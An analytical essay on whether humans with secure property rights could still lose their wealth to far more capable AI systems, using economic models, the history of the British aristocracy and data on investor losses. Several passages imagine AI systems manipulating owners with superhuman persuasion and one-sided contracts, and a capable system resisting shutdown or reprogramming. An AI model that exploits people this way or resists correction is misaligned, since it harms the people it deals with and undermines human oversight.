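# Losing Wealth to Smarter Minds: How Cognitively Outmatched Owners Fare with Secure Property

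## How secure property could be lost through lawful dealings

Most people live on wages, their own or those of someone who supports them. If AI systems come to do nearly all paid work better and more cheaply than humans, wages will support few people, and the rest will have to live on what they own (land, shares, bonds, buildings) or on what governments pay them. Some writers think humans would live well in an economy run by far more capable machines, because it would be enormously rich, so long as the law went on protecting their property. Others worry that people could lose their wealth even if the law did protect it. An owner whose rights everybody respects can still sign a bad contract, sell too cheaply, buy something he does not understand, or hire a manager who cheats him.

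### The case for relying on property rights

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson argued that humans could live comfortably among vastly more capable robots. He asked readers to imagine that they had to leave their country and choose another. They would want good things to buy at low prices, some demand for their own skills, and little risk of robbery. Few would look for a nation of short, stupid, sickly people, or choose by how the inhabitants answer survey questions about their values. Someone choosing a place to retire could drop the demand for skills and keep the rest. Hanson thought that living among the robots would be much like this kind of retirement, because humans would have little to sell and would mainly need the robots to respect their property. If the robots kept the peace with humans under the same law they used among themselves, human savings should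 buy a comfortable, if not central, place in a very rich world.

Hanson did not explain why the robots would keep to such a law once they could safely break it. Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, suggests that they would fear the consequences. He gives the example of Alaska, whose total wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The other forty-nine states could take it by amending the constitution to strip Alaskans of all their rights, and they would win a civil war over it. Assadi grants that other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks they hold back mainly because they fear what would follow. Once people see one group lose everything, they wonder who is next, and they stop working and investing. The same logic protects weak parties in ordinary commerce. Amazon does not take a beach vendor's ice cream, even though he has none of its lawyers, software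 or capital.

Assadi therefore proposes that AI systems with lasting goals of their own should have the right to earn wages, hold property and make contracts, which would give them something to lose if property became insecure. Even if humans lived entirely on income from what they own, robbing them would still frighten every other owner. He admits that the reasoning fails if a single AI system quickly outgrows all of civilization, since it would have no other owners to worry about. He puts the chance of the runaway software improvement that might produce such a system at 5 to 10 percent. The reasoning would also fail if AI systems could coordinate so well that they no longer needed property rules to keep order among themselves, or if they settled on a rule that only AI systems may own things.

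Daniel Filan was not convinced by this in *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a February 2026 episode of his podcast AXRP. He argued that an ordinary American can easily picture himself in an Alaskan's place, but AI systems that do all the useful work have less reason to see themselves in humans who do none. They could keep property rights only for those who still produce something. Assadi answered by imagining three grades of AI system, from weak to strong. Newer systems will one day make the weak ones obsolete too, while the weak ones still hold the property they have saved. If everyone has by then accepted that the useless may lose their property, the weak systems will be the next to lose theirs, and they can foresee this. Filan noted that this answer requires AI progress to continue long after humans have dropped out of the economy.

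The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein make a related proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. Under current law, AI systems are the property of the companies that make them, and a company that finds its system pursuing the wrong goals will want to switch it off or reprogram it. A capable system would have reason to resist, and the company would have reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does best by attacking whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace. A promise never to switch the systems off would not help much, because nobody could hold humans to it. A treaty between humans and AI systems not to destroy each other would also be unenforceable, because the side that was destroyed could not sue.

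They recommend many small bargains. AI systems would get the basic private law rights that corporations already have, to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries. Humans might, for example, trade computing power for a cure for a cancer. Each side gives up something it values less than what it gets, so the gains accumulate, and a side that destroyed the other would lose all future trades. Salib and Goldstein expect humans to have things to sell for longer than many suppose. Even a system that is better at everything may gain by leaving less valuable tasks to humans, because its own time is so valuable. Economists call this comparative advantage. Assadi's version does not depend on it, since his humans need not work at all. Neither version is meant to remove every danger, and Salib and Goldstein also want legal duties for AI systems, including penalties for fraud.

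### Dispossession within the rules

A retiree can lose his savings through lawful deals, even in a country without thieves. Hanson judges a country by whether its people prey on newcomers, and the ice cream seller is safe in the sense that Amazon will not seize his cart. But this doesn't tell us how he would fare under a long supply contract written by Amazon's lawyers. Salib and Goldstein address this more directly, arguing that contracts leave both sides better off, but that is reliably true only when each side can judge what it is giving and getting.

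*The Problem*, an essay by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that building superintelligent AI with anything like present methods would probably end in human extinction. On the internet forum LessWrong, one reader replied that competing AI firms would all have an interest in keeping property secure. Another commenter objected that economic agents much smarter than today's firms, following market incentives and with no built-in benevolence toward humans, could take everything from ordinary people by means that society already accepts: manipulative advertising, small print, captured regulators, and lobbying for new laws. The commenter concluded that someone would have to build in benevolence deliberately, because markets would not supply it.

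Much of the argument that followed was about English history. The commenter's standing example was enclosure, the conversion of common land into private property. As *Big Tech is Like the Enclosure Movement* (2026) recounts, Parliament passed hundreds of private acts between 1750 and 1850, each of which extinguished common rights over a particular area. The landowners who gained belonged to the class that controlled Parliament, and the commoners received poor compensation or none. One reply was that England went on to lead the industrial revolution, with more food and eventually higher living standards for every class. The commenter did not dispute that later generations did better, and answered that the peasants who lost their land mostly stayed poor and landless until they died. To the suggestion that AI, too, might create more winners than losers, the commenter replied that the winners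 could be a trillion AI systems and a handful of humans. (The commenter also softened the original claim, from all humans losing out to most of them.)

The reader who had defended property rights also compared AI firms to lawyers and accountants. These specialists in contracts could in theory conspire to write agreements that left their clients with nothing, but they collect somewhat inflated fees instead, which is safer and much easier to organize. The reader thought AI firms would probably do the same. A third participant doubted that the comparison would hold if the lawyers outnumbered everyone else by millions, thought faster and had the stronger army.

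An earlier exchange, in the comments on So8res's *Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk* (2023), dealt more directly with persuasion. One participant suggested giving every living human a secure title to a small piece of the universe, to keep or trade. A second expected AI systems to offer deals that appeal to people in the short run but leave the AI systems owning everything in the long run, much as loan sharks do with people who are bad with money. The first participant thought that people who care about the distant future could keep their share while others sold, and that a society able to outlaw mind control could also outlaw extreme persuasion. The second argued that even somewhat superhuman sales and advertising would be enough to shrink the human share year after year. By the end, the first participant claimed only that good enforcement was possible in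 principle.

A separate LessWrong post illustrates the worry with the French nobility, who lost their capital to revolutionaries by force. In the post's hypothetical, one part of the nobility instead makes the laws so complex, and the kingdom's finances so full of loopholes, that the other nobles lose everything by due process. Beren Millidge has drawn a similar parallel with declining aristocracies.

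### Kinds of loss and kinds of dealing

These writers are often not discussing the same thing, because "losing your property" covers several different events. *Expropriation* means taking property without the owner's agreement, either by force or by changing the law. The Bolsheviks used force between 1918 and 1921, when they requisitioned peasants' crops and nationalized industry without payment. Assadi told Filan that industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. He thinks such takings rarely profit the takers, and that the United States' seizure of American Indian land was no exception. Parliament expropriated property by changing the law, through the Enclosure Acts.

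*Dilution* is a fall in an owner's share of all wealth, and it can happen while the owner grows richer. Someone who owns $100,000 in an economy worth $1 million has a tenth of it. If his holdings double while the economy grows tenfold, he has twice the money but only a fiftieth of the total. He may have less influence than before, even though nobody has taken any of his property.

*Wealth drain* is the loss of wealth through dealings the law treats as valid, or through abuses it forbids but fails to stop, while ownership rights stay formally in force. A LessWrong commenter gave the example of an AI system that writes a very convincing offer to buy back a person's shares, and the person accepts a price far below the shares' value. The person owned the shares until the sale, and a court would see an ordinary sale.

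On these definitions, the lawful-dispossession comment conflates draining wealth with expropriation. Advertising and small print drain wealth, while lobbying for a statute that strips people of their land is expropriation, even when it is lawful. Lobbying for weaker consumer protection falls somewhere between the two, because it leaves everyone's title alone but makes future bad contracts easier to enforce.

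It also matters whom the owner is dealing with. A *counterparty* is the other side of a contract or trade, and owes the owner no loyalty. A car dealer, for example, may not lie about a car's mileage, but he need not mention that a competitor charges less. An *agent* is a person or system that acts for someone else, called the *principal*. Fund managers are agents, and so is software that books a traveler's flights. Some agents are also *fiduciaries*, whom the law requires to act for the other person's benefit. They owe a duty of loyalty, so they may not use their position to enrich themselves, and a duty of care, so they must work competently and prudently. A trustee who looks after a child's inheritance is the standard example. An owner who feels outmatched by counterparties can hire an agent to deal with them, but he then has to worry about whether the agent is loyal and competent.

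### The argument in five premises

The case for expecting a ruinous wealth drain comes to this:

1. Courts and governments enforce human property rights, and AI systems respect them.
2. Human owners must still trade, or have someone manage their property for them.
3. In these dealings, less capable minds systematically accept worse terms.
4. Law and competition do not correct this enough.
5. The resulting losses outrun the returns on what the owners hold.

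If all five premises are true, human owners as a class grow poorer while their rights stay intact, though a few individuals might avoid this. The argument depends on every premise, so a reader who rejects any of them can reject the conclusion, but the grounds for doing so may not always be reassuring.

The premise that property rights are enforced would be false if AI systems or governments took human property, as Filan fears they might once humans produce nothing. The quality of owners' contracts would then hardly matter.

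Owners could avoid trading and delegating if their income arrived without any decision by them and they could spend it without much risk. The LessWrong post about the French nobility points out that small investors already share a market with hedge funds that use satellite photographs to estimate shops' customer numbers. The small investors do well enough by buying and holding a broad fund. The premise would be false if something like this continued to work, or if the law put property into a form that its owner could not sell. It would be true if owners had to keep choosing managers, voting on mergers, renewing leases and checking that they had received what they were due.

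Getting worse terms can mean gaining little from a deal or losing money on it. Every party to a deal has a *reservation price*, the worst price at which it still gains. Suppose a treatment costs $1 to provide and is worth $1,000 to a patient. A seller who charges him $990 takes nearly all the benefit of the trade, but the patient is still $10 better off. If the seller talks him into paying $1,500, he loses $500. The premise that weaker parties get worse terms would be false if they made mistakes in both directions that roughly cancelled out, or if they could protect themselves with simple habits such as refusing any offer they did not understand. If they merely got small gains, the drain on their wealth would have to come from high prices reducing their savings, not from trades that leave them worse off than no trade. Salib and Goldstein's bargains are worth making as long as the price is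 no worse than each party's reservation price.

Courts and regulators would correct the problem if they set aside or prevented exploitative bargains quickly enough that few owners suffered lasting harm. Competition would too, if rival sellers undercut anyone who charged the patient $990. Competition might also supply honest help. The defender of property rights in the LessWrong thread expected people to have "guardian angel" AI systems that act for them as lawyers and financial advisers do now, with track records to show which ones were faithful. A skeptic imagined two such advisers who agree about everything a human can check within three months but disagree about what a decision will do in five years. The reply was that most claims can be checked eventually, though checking takes resources. The fourth premise is false if owners can do that checking before they lose their money.

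The last premise depends on how an owner's losses compare with his returns. An owner who earns 10 percent a year on his capital, spends 4 percent and loses 3 percent to bad dealings still grows richer by about 3 percent a year. If the losses rise to 7 percent, he grows poorer. So the argument fails if AI makes capital productive enough to cover both what outmatched owners spend and what they lose through bad dealings. Hanson's retirees could then be cheated fairly often without growing poorer.

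## Falling share and falling wealth: how losses compound

An owner who earns 10 percent a year on his wealth, spends 4 percent and loses 3 percent to bad deals still gets 3 percent richer every year. But he may end up with a tiny share of the economy, and with far less than he would have had without those losses. How far he falls behind depends on how long the losses last and how fast everyone else's wealth grows.

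### A model of one owner's wealth

Suppose an owner starts with wealth W₀. Each year he earns a return r, spends a fraction s of his wealth and loses a fraction L through bad dealings. If these rates stay constant and compound continuously, his wealth after t years is

W(t) = W₀ exp((r − s − L)t)

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. His wealth falls when s and L together exceed r. To find his share of all wealth, divide by an economy whose total wealth grows at rate g. The share changes at the rate r − s − L − g, so it falls whenever his own wealth grows more slowly than the total.

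The table shows an owner who earns a 10 percent return and spends 4 percent, assuming total wealth also grows at 10 percent. It might grow that fast if AI systems that spent almost nothing on themselves owned most of it.

| Loss rate per year | Growth of his wealth per year | Wealth after 50 years (start = 1) | Share after 50 years (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | 20.1 | 13.5 |
| 1% | 5% | 12.2 | 8.2 |
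| 3% | 3% | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| 6% | 0% | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 7% | −1% | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Even if he loses nothing to bad dealings, the owner keeps less than a seventh of his original share, because he spends part of his return while others reinvest all of theirs. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) expect such differences to widen inequality among humans too. They argue that inequality used to limit itself because a worker can use only so many tools, so as the rich accumulated capital, returns fell and wages rose. Once machines can do all the work, this no longer happens, and any lasting difference in how much people save or earn on their investments widens the gap between them indefinitely. Large investors may also earn higher returns because they can buy into young private companies that are closed to most people. A falling share is therefore weak evidence that anyone is taking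 advantage of an owner.

### How ordinary dealings add up

Even moderately bad deals can cost an owner a few percent of his wealth a year. Suppose he has $1 million and spends $50,000 a year, or 5 percent of it, but sellers have a 20 percent advantage over him, so he gets goods worth only $40,000 at fair prices. The other $10,000 is a loss of 1 percent of his wealth, so in the model s is 4 percent and L is 1 percent. If he cut his budget to $40,000 to protect his savings, he would get only $32,000 worth of goods, and the loss would lower his standard of living instead.

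He might also sell and reinvest a fifth of his holdings each year at prices 5 percent worse than fair, which costs another 1 percent of his wealth. A manager who skims 1 percent of everything brings the total to 3 percent. The loss from each kind of dealing is the fraction of his wealth that passes through it, multiplied by the percentage he loses on it. He can therefore protect himself by trading less or bargaining better. Trading less helps less against a manager, who handles the whole fortune all the time.

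Over 50 years, losing 1 percent a year removes about 39 percent of what the owner would otherwise have had, and losing 3 percent a year removes about 78 percent. These percentages are the same whatever he earns or spends. An owner losing 3 percent a year in a booming economy might never notice, because he would compare his wealth with what he started with. He would have 4.5 times as much as at the start, but without the losses he would have had 20 times as much.

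The loss rate could also rise if AI systems kept improving and their human customers did not. Suppose it starts at 1 percent and rises by 0.2 percentage points a year. The owner gets richer for 25 years, until he has nearly twice his original wealth, and for the first two decades his account statements would show only slowing growth. Then he gets poorer, and by year 50 he is back to his original wealth and the loss rate is 11 percent a year.

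Some losses come all at once. Suppose every owner has a 1 percent chance each year of signing a contract that ruins him. After 50 years, about 61 percent of owners will be untouched (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605) and the rest will have nothing. Owners as a class lose about 39 percent of their wealth on average, the same as if each had steadily lost 1 percent a year, so the two cases would look identical in statistics on total human wealth. But with the steady loss, everyone keeps about 61 percent of what he would have had. If the disasters struck independently, owners could insure one another for a premium of roughly 1 percent a year, which would replace the risk of ruin with a steady loss. Insurance would work much less well if one persuasive offer, or one bad adviser used by millions, ruined them all together.

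### Millidge's leak

Beren Millidge applies this kind of compounding to humanity as a whole. He argues that owning the capital in an AI economy would not be enough for humans to keep control of it. He points out that landed aristocrats entered the industrial revolution with most of the capital and control of the government, yet within one or two centuries they were minor players at best, and in many countries this happened peacefully.

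One reason Millidge gives is that capital shifted from farmland to factories, railways and canals, which earned much higher returns and could expand far more. Industrialists who began with little overtook the landowners. Aristocrats could in principle have bought a share of everything, but he thinks this is hard when much of the growth comes from firms that do not exist yet.

Newcomers also kept much of the value they created. A landlord knew roughly what a field would yield, so he could charge a tenant farmer nearly all of the surplus. He could not do the same to a manufacturer because he did not know what a factory on the site would earn, and the manufacturer did. To capture all the value, owners of capital would have to act as a monopoly and charge each user the most that user would pay, and in a new industry nobody knows what that is. Newcomers, which in Millidge's version of the future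 are AI systems, keep the rest and reinvest it.

Millidge then supposes that incumbents capture 99 percent of the value in each "round" of growth and newcomers get the other 1 percent. The incumbents' share after n rounds is 0.99 to the power n, which reaches one half after about 69 rounds. He thinks incumbents have usually captured far less than 99 percent, probably under half. He does not say how long a round lasts, only that faster growth shortens it. Incumbents would take nearly 1,400 years to lose half their share if a round lasted 20 years, but could lose it within a lifetime if a round lasted one year.

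This loss of share is mostly dilution, which happens when other people's wealth grows faster than the incumbents' does. A landlord who leases a site to a manufacturer may get a higher rent than any farmer would pay, and the deal makes him richer even though the manufacturer gains more. Incumbents can lose share this way without making any trade they should have refused.

This arithmetic assumes that wealth flows only from humans to AI systems. Suppose instead that humans lose 3 percent of their wealth to AI systems each year, AI systems lose 1 percent of theirs to humans, and both otherwise grow at the same rate. The human share then settles at a quarter instead of falling to zero. Taxes on AI-held wealth could provide the return flow for as long as governments could collect them. One reader of Millidge's essay objected on different grounds that humans would probably keep most of the capital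 if they could make AI systems fully loyal, because they would then be like aristocrats whose industrialists and workers were devoted to enriching them.

Millidge thinks humans will probably live much better than they do now even as their share of wealth shrinks, and that those who start with significant capital and invest it well will see it grow rapidly. He would rather be a minor rich person today, with modern medicine and a house in the country, than a powerful lord several centuries ago. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) are more pessimistic about a similar case, a "dual" economy in which AI systems own capital and respect human property, but the human share still gradually vanishes. They expect the AI systems to capture all the benefits of faster growth while the human economy stays relatively stagnant. In the model,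 the disagreement is about r, which depends on whether human-owned capital would earn the returns of the AI economy or only those of the old one.

### What happened to the British aristocracy

If the aristocracy is the precedent, it matters how its members lost their money. In the older account, the causes were farming and taxes. According to the London Review of Books review of *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy*, the historian David Cannadine found that many landed families, especially the less affluent, collapsed financially between 1875 and 1925. Imports from the Americas had pushed down the price of grain and meat for decades. Income tax eventually reached 97.5 percent and death duties 65 percent.

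Bond and Morton (2024), in *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, tested this account against probate records, which value what people left at death. They found records for 3,074 of the 4,014 hereditary peers who died in those years. Farmland lost almost two thirds of its value in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, yet the peers' wealth held up, which suggests that many had already moved money out of land. The decline began among peers who inherited their titles shortly after the First World War. In 1920 the top rate of inheritance tax doubled from 20 to 40 percent, and peers who inherited from then on left nearly £10 million less on average, in 2018 prices. Tax avoidance probably explains some of that fall, since the figures leave out money in trusts.

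The peers' fortunes also moved with those of other rich people. The richest 1 percent owned about 70 percent of Britain's wealth at the end of the nineteenth century and less than 20 percent by the early 1980s. For most of this period, the average peer remained several times richer than the average member of that top 1 percent. This is evidence against the idea that clever industrialists took naive aristocrats' wealth through bad bargains, because the aristocrats should then have fallen behind the industrialists. The comparison is imperfect because successful businessmen were also receiving peerages. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth*, an earlier analysis of peers' probate records, found that these new peers' wealth obscured some of the decline between the wars, though the gap between old and new titles later disappeared.

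Lesser landowners did not fare badly either. Rothery's *The wealth of the English landed gentry, 1870–1935* traced 250 landowners from three counties and found that they kept up their personal wealth through the farming slump by moving into other investments. The usual estimate is that landowners sold around 6 million acres between 1910 and 1921, mostly to their own tenants. High land prices encouraged the sales, and laws of 1882 and 1890 had made it easier to sell estates tied up by family settlements. Rothery's sample leans toward the wealthier gentry, and his figures mostly leave out settled property, so his findings may miss families who did worse.

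Landowners who dealt directly with industrialists sometimes had the stronger bargaining position. A railway company could not route its line around every stubborn owner, and *The Extortion of High Prices for Land* complains that landowners almost always got much more than the market price. The tract is hostile to landowners and may exaggerate. Still, the railway company surely knew more than the squire about what the line would earn, and he could still charge it a high price because it needed his particular field. Humans who owned something AI systems could not do without might have the same protection.

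None of these records shows the terms of individual contracts, so some aristocrats may have lost a lot to sharp dealers. But the evidence points mainly to taxation and the broad fall in the wealth share of the rich. Britain is not typical, because revolutions and land reforms elsewhere ruined many noble families by expropriating them. The analogy supports Millidge's prediction of a falling share much better than the prediction of a ruinous wealth drain. It is weak evidence of what happens when one side is far more intelligent than the other, because an aristocrat could hire a lawyer as clever as the industrialist's.

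### Survival, comfort and influence

*Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) reports that the wealth peers left at death began to recover in the 1980s and returned to Victorian levels in real terms, but not relative to the rest of the economy. Someone who wants wealth for what it buys might call this a recovery, while someone who wants it for relative standing might not.

To survive, an owner must be able to pay for necessities, and he can't cut his food and rent indefinitely. The simple model understates the danger to poorer owners because it assumes that spending falls in proportion to wealth. Suppose an owner needs $40,000 a year and earns 10 percent a year on his wealth. Without losses, $400,000 will support him forever. With losses of 3 percent a year, he needs about $571,000. If he starts with $500,000, he runs out of money in about 30 years, but without the losses he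 would have about $2.4 million by then. A rich owner could easily bear the same loss rate. Trammell and Patel note that about a quarter of Americans have no net wealth. Those Americans would depend on transfers however well the law protected property.

Comfort also depends mainly on absolute wealth, as long as the prices of the things people want don't rise. But the prices of goods in fixed supply could rise. Growiec and colleagues warn that two economies on one planet might come into conflict over energy, land and minerals. If land prices rose as fast as total wealth, the owner who loses 3 percent a year would have 4.5 times his original money after 50 years but could buy only 3 percent as much land with it. He would be much safer if he already owned his home and kept it. Some land might not become so expensive, since Trammell and Patel expect the very rich to bid for the most beautiful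 beach, but not for ordinary houses around Kansas City.

Influence depends much more on share. An owner whose wealth has doubled can still lose every auction, shareholder vote and lobbying contest to rivals whose wealth has grown a hundredfold. Even a large share may not be enough, since British peers were still very rich when Parliament doubled the tax on their estates. Humans with a tiny share would have to rely on others to keep enforcing the laws that protect their property, and a change in those laws could take everything they own, even if they had lost nothing through bad deals.

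## Trading against better-informed parties

How much an owner loses to bad deals depends partly on how much more the other side knows. Economists have modeled this problem since at least 1970, and in their models the less-informed side does not always lose money. People who know they are at a disadvantage can often avoid losses, although they may have to pass up good deals to do it.

### How a market can collapse

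Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) describes a used-car market in which only the seller knows how good each car is. In a rescaled version of his example, the cars' values to their owners range evenly from $0 to $100, and every car is worth one and a half times as much to a buyer. The average car is worth $50 to its owner and $75 to a buyer, so both sides could gain if every car changed hands.

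Suppose the going price is $60. Owners who value their cars at more than $60 keep them, so the cars on sale are worth an average of $30 to their owners and $45 to a buyer, who loses $15 on average. If buyers offer only $45, owners who value their cars at more than that also keep them, and the average car left on sale is worth $33.75 to a buyer. At any price p, the average car on sale is worth p/2 to its owner and 0.75p to a buyer, so buyers lose an average of a quarter of what they pay. Buyers who understand this offer nothing, and the market collapses.

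The market collapses because only the sellers know how good each car is. If they knew as little as the buyers, everyone would treat every car as average, and any price between $50 and $75 would suit both sides. When the market collapses, a careful buyer keeps his money and goes without a car, so he is no poorer, though he and the seller miss a joint gain of about $25. But a naive buyer who pays $60 for what he takes to be an average car loses $15.

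Even large, expert firms protect themselves by refusing to deal with better-informed customers. Akerlof cites a 1956 survey in which 63 percent of Americans aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, but only 31 percent of those over 65 did. Older customers knew more about their health than insurers did, and a higher premium would have attracted mainly the sickest.

Human owners will often sell to buyers who know more than they do. Suppose a woman owns land that may have minerals under it. As far as she knows, it is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100 to her. An AI system knows the exact figure and values the land at one and a half times as much. If she asks for $60, the system buys only when the land is worth at least $40 to her. The land she sells is worth $70 on average, so she loses $10 per sale, even though she asked for more than the average value of $50. If she asks for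 $90, she sells only land worth at least $60, which averages $80. She gains $10 per sale but sells only 40 percent of the time. Her break-even price is $75, but she can calculate it only if she knows the range of possible values and how much more the land is worth to the buyer.

Akerlof thought that merchants who could recognize and guarantee quality might make such trades possible again. They could keep up to the full difference between the least the seller would accept and the most the buyer would pay. If AI systems were the only ones able to judge quality, they might revive the market and take nearly all the benefit, unless they had to compete with one another.

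### When to refuse a bet

A car is worth more to the buyer than to the seller, so both miss out on a gain if they don't trade. Many financial trades, however, are bets in which one side can gain only what the other loses. In *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, Milgrom and Stokey (1982) asked whether a grain trader who receives a private crop report halfway through the season should speculate on it. They proved that, under certain conditions, nobody will bet against him.

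Their no-trade theorem assumes that everyone is risk-averse and that, after earlier trading, no further trade could help one person without hurting another. People may disagree about how likely events are, but they must agree on how to interpret new information. It must also be common knowledge that the proposed trade is feasible and that everyone is willing to make it, meaning that everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Under these conditions, private information cannot produce a trade that anyone strictly prefers to no trade. If everyone strictly dislikes risk, they do not trade at all.

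The reason is that nobody in this situation needs to trade for cash, goods or insurance. Their only motive is the hope of winning a bet, and the other side's willingness to take the bet is evidence that it is a bad one. The economist Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's remark that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

Milgrom and Stokey show how much reasoning it can take to see that a bet is not worth accepting. Two people consider a one-dollar bet, and each has a private clue that seems to give him a two-thirds chance of winning. Taken together, the two clues make the odds even. Naive people take the bet, and so do people who think one step further. They ask whether the other person would accept in every situation consistent with their own clue, find that he would, and conclude that they learn nothing from his acceptance. To discover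 that the bet goes ahead only when the odds are even, a person must also work out when the other, reasoning the same way, would refuse. He then declines if he dislikes risk at all.

If an owner knows she is outmatched and her investments already suit her, she can turn down every offer whose only attraction is a possible profit. She doesn't need to know what the other side knows, and under the theorem's conditions she gives up nothing by refusing.

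### What it costs to trade when you must

Sometimes she has to trade anyway, perhaps to pay a hospital bill. Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, analyzed the cost of trading with a dealer who posts the same prices for everyone and cannot tell who is informed. Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth $110 or $90. A fraction m of traders know its value, and they buy if it is $110 and sell if it is $90. Of the rest, half buy and half sell, for reasons of their own. Competition forces the dealer to set prices at which he just breaks even on average.

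If the share is worth $110, the next trader buys with probability m + (1 − m)/2, which equals (1 + m)/2. If it is worth $90, only uninformed traders buy, so the probability is (1 − m)/2. The two values were equally likely beforehand, so by Bayes' rule a dealer who receives a buy order should think the share is worth $110 with probability (1 + m)/2. His break-even selling price, the *ask*, is therefore

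ask = 110 × (1 + m)/2 + 90 × (1 − m)/2 = 100 + 10m

By the same reasoning, his buying price, the *bid*, is 100 − 10m. An uninformed trader pays 100 + 10m, or receives 100 − 10m, for a share worth $100 on average, so she loses an average of 10m per trade.

If a fifth of traders are informed, the ask is $102 and the bid is $98. An uninformed trader loses $2 per trade and an informed one gains $8. There are four uninformed traders for every informed one, so the dealer breaks even. *The Privacy Subsidy in Glosten-Milgrom* (2026) gives the general rule that the gap between ask and bid is the informed fraction times the range of possible values. Trading therefore costs more when informed traders are common or the value is very uncertain. It costs less for an owner who can wait, since both prices move toward the true value as trading continues, as *Information thermodynamics of financial markets*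 (2020) explains.

These losses can be small. If the owner sells 4 percent of her shares each year to live on and loses 2 percent on each trade, she loses 0.08 percent of her wealth a year. Someone equally ignorant who sells his whole portfolio once a year and buys another loses 4 percent, fifty times as much.

### How much individual investors lose

Many people trade far more than they need to. Barber and Odean (2000), in *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth*, studied 66,465 households with accounts at a large American discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The average household replaced 75 percent of its shares each year and earned 16.4 percent a year, while the market returned 17.9 percent. The households that traded most earned 11.4 percent. Over six years at those rates, $10,000 would have grown to about $26,900 in the market but $19,100 for the busiest traders. Barber and Odean think overconfidence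 can explain the heavy trading and the poor returns that followed. Most of the shortfall came from trading costs, so the study doesn't show that cleverer traders took the money.

Taiwan offers better evidence about who gains. In *Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?*, Barber, Lee and colleagues (2009) used the complete trading records of every investor there to compare individuals with institutions. Individuals as a group earned 3.8 percentage points a year less because of their trading, while institutions earned 1.5 points more. The individuals' losses equaled 2.2 percent of Taiwan's gross domestic product. Nearly all their trading losses came from aggressive orders, which are priced to go through at once.

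UC Davis' *Individuals Lose Playing the Market* put the total loss of Taiwanese individuals at $32 billion. In it, Brad Barber described the result as an "unambiguous wealth transfer" from them to foreigners, but some of the money went to commissions and transaction taxes. An owner who lost 3.8 percent a year for 50 years would end up with about 15 percent of what he would otherwise have had.

India's market regulator, SEBI, measured losses in a much riskier market, futures and options on shares and share indexes. Its study, *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)* (Patankar and Rath, 2026), used client records from 15 large brokers, which cover about 90 percent of the individuals in this market, and subtracted transaction costs from each person's profit or loss. In the year to March 2026, 87.7 percent of individuals lost money. Their combined net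 loss was about ₹917 billion, or ₹117,000 each on average. About three quarters of those whose declared income was available earned less than ₹500,000 a year.

Patankar and Rath also used exchange data on all traders to see who profited. Before costs, derivatives trading is close to zero-sum. Individuals lost about ₹722 billion that year, while firms trading with their own money made ₹445 billion and foreign investors made ₹139 billion. Firms that used trading algorithms earned 99 percent of those two groups' profits. This doesn't prove that the algorithms were responsible, because Patankar and Rath counted a firm as using algorithms if it placed even one algorithmic order during the year. Their study is descriptive, and some people may trade options for excitement, as others buy lottery tickets.

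Few of these people seem to have traded because they needed cash. In the same year, 59 percent of the turnover in index options was in contracts traded on the day they expired. About 4.6 million people who had traded the year before stayed out, but experience did little to help those who continued. According to Open Magazine's *SEBI F&O Loss Study Explained*, about 90 percent of people who had lost money two years running and kept trading lost again the next year. Patankar and Rath report a similar finding from Brazil, where 97 percent of people who day-traded index futures for more than 300 days lost money.

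So the no-trade theorem describes people's behavior poorly. It works better as advice, since most of the Indian traders would have been richer if they had not traded.

### Holding the whole market

An owner who wants shares but doesn't want to bet against better-informed people can buy an index fund, which holds a slice of every company in a market and trades very little. The economist William Sharpe gave the standard arithmetical argument for doing so. Suppose index funds own 40 percent of a market that returns 10 percent in a year. Their holders earn 10 percent, less a small fee. Everyone else owns the remaining 60 percent of each company, so their average return before costs is also 10 percent. A brilliant AI trader can earn 20 percent only if other active traders earn less than 10, so its extra gains come from them and not from index holders who aren't trading.

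Index holders trade a little when they buy in or sell to pay their bills, and the fund itself trades when the index changes. These trades should cost them very little in the American stock market, judging by *The Value of Information* (Kadan and Manela, 2026), which uses price and order records from September 2003 to December 2024 to estimate how much uninformed traders lose. Such traders lose when the price rises as they buy or falls as they sell, so Kadan and Manela multiplied small price changes by the net buying or selling that accompanied them and added up the results. They didn't need to identify which orders were uninformed, because in standard models informed traders spread their orders out smoothly to avoid moving the price, and those orders drop out of the sum.

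The losses came to about 0.04 percent of the market's value each year, while investors paid about 0.50 percent in fees to managers who tried to beat the market. On $1 million of shares, that is $400 lost to informed traders and $5,000 paid to managers. The 0.04 percent is an average over all shares, most of which are rarely traded, so frequent traders lose a much larger percentage. More capable AI traders might also take more than informed traders do now. Even so, the losses of someone who just holds shares could grow tenfold and still be smaller than today's fees for active management.

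Millidge's doubt about buying a share of everything applies to index funds too, since ordinary ones leave out private companies. Venture capital funds own some of these companies, but outsiders find it hard to invest in the good funds, and a pension fund that does invest may go through several middlemen who each take a cut. The fastest-growing companies may need so little outside money that they never offer most of their shares for sale.

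An index fund holder who misses the growth of private AI companies mainly ends up with a smaller share of total wealth. She could also become poorer in absolute terms if those companies took customers from the listed ones she owns. When private companies go public, she faces a version of the lemons problem, because their owners choose when to sell, while an index fund buys once a company joins the index, without judging the price.

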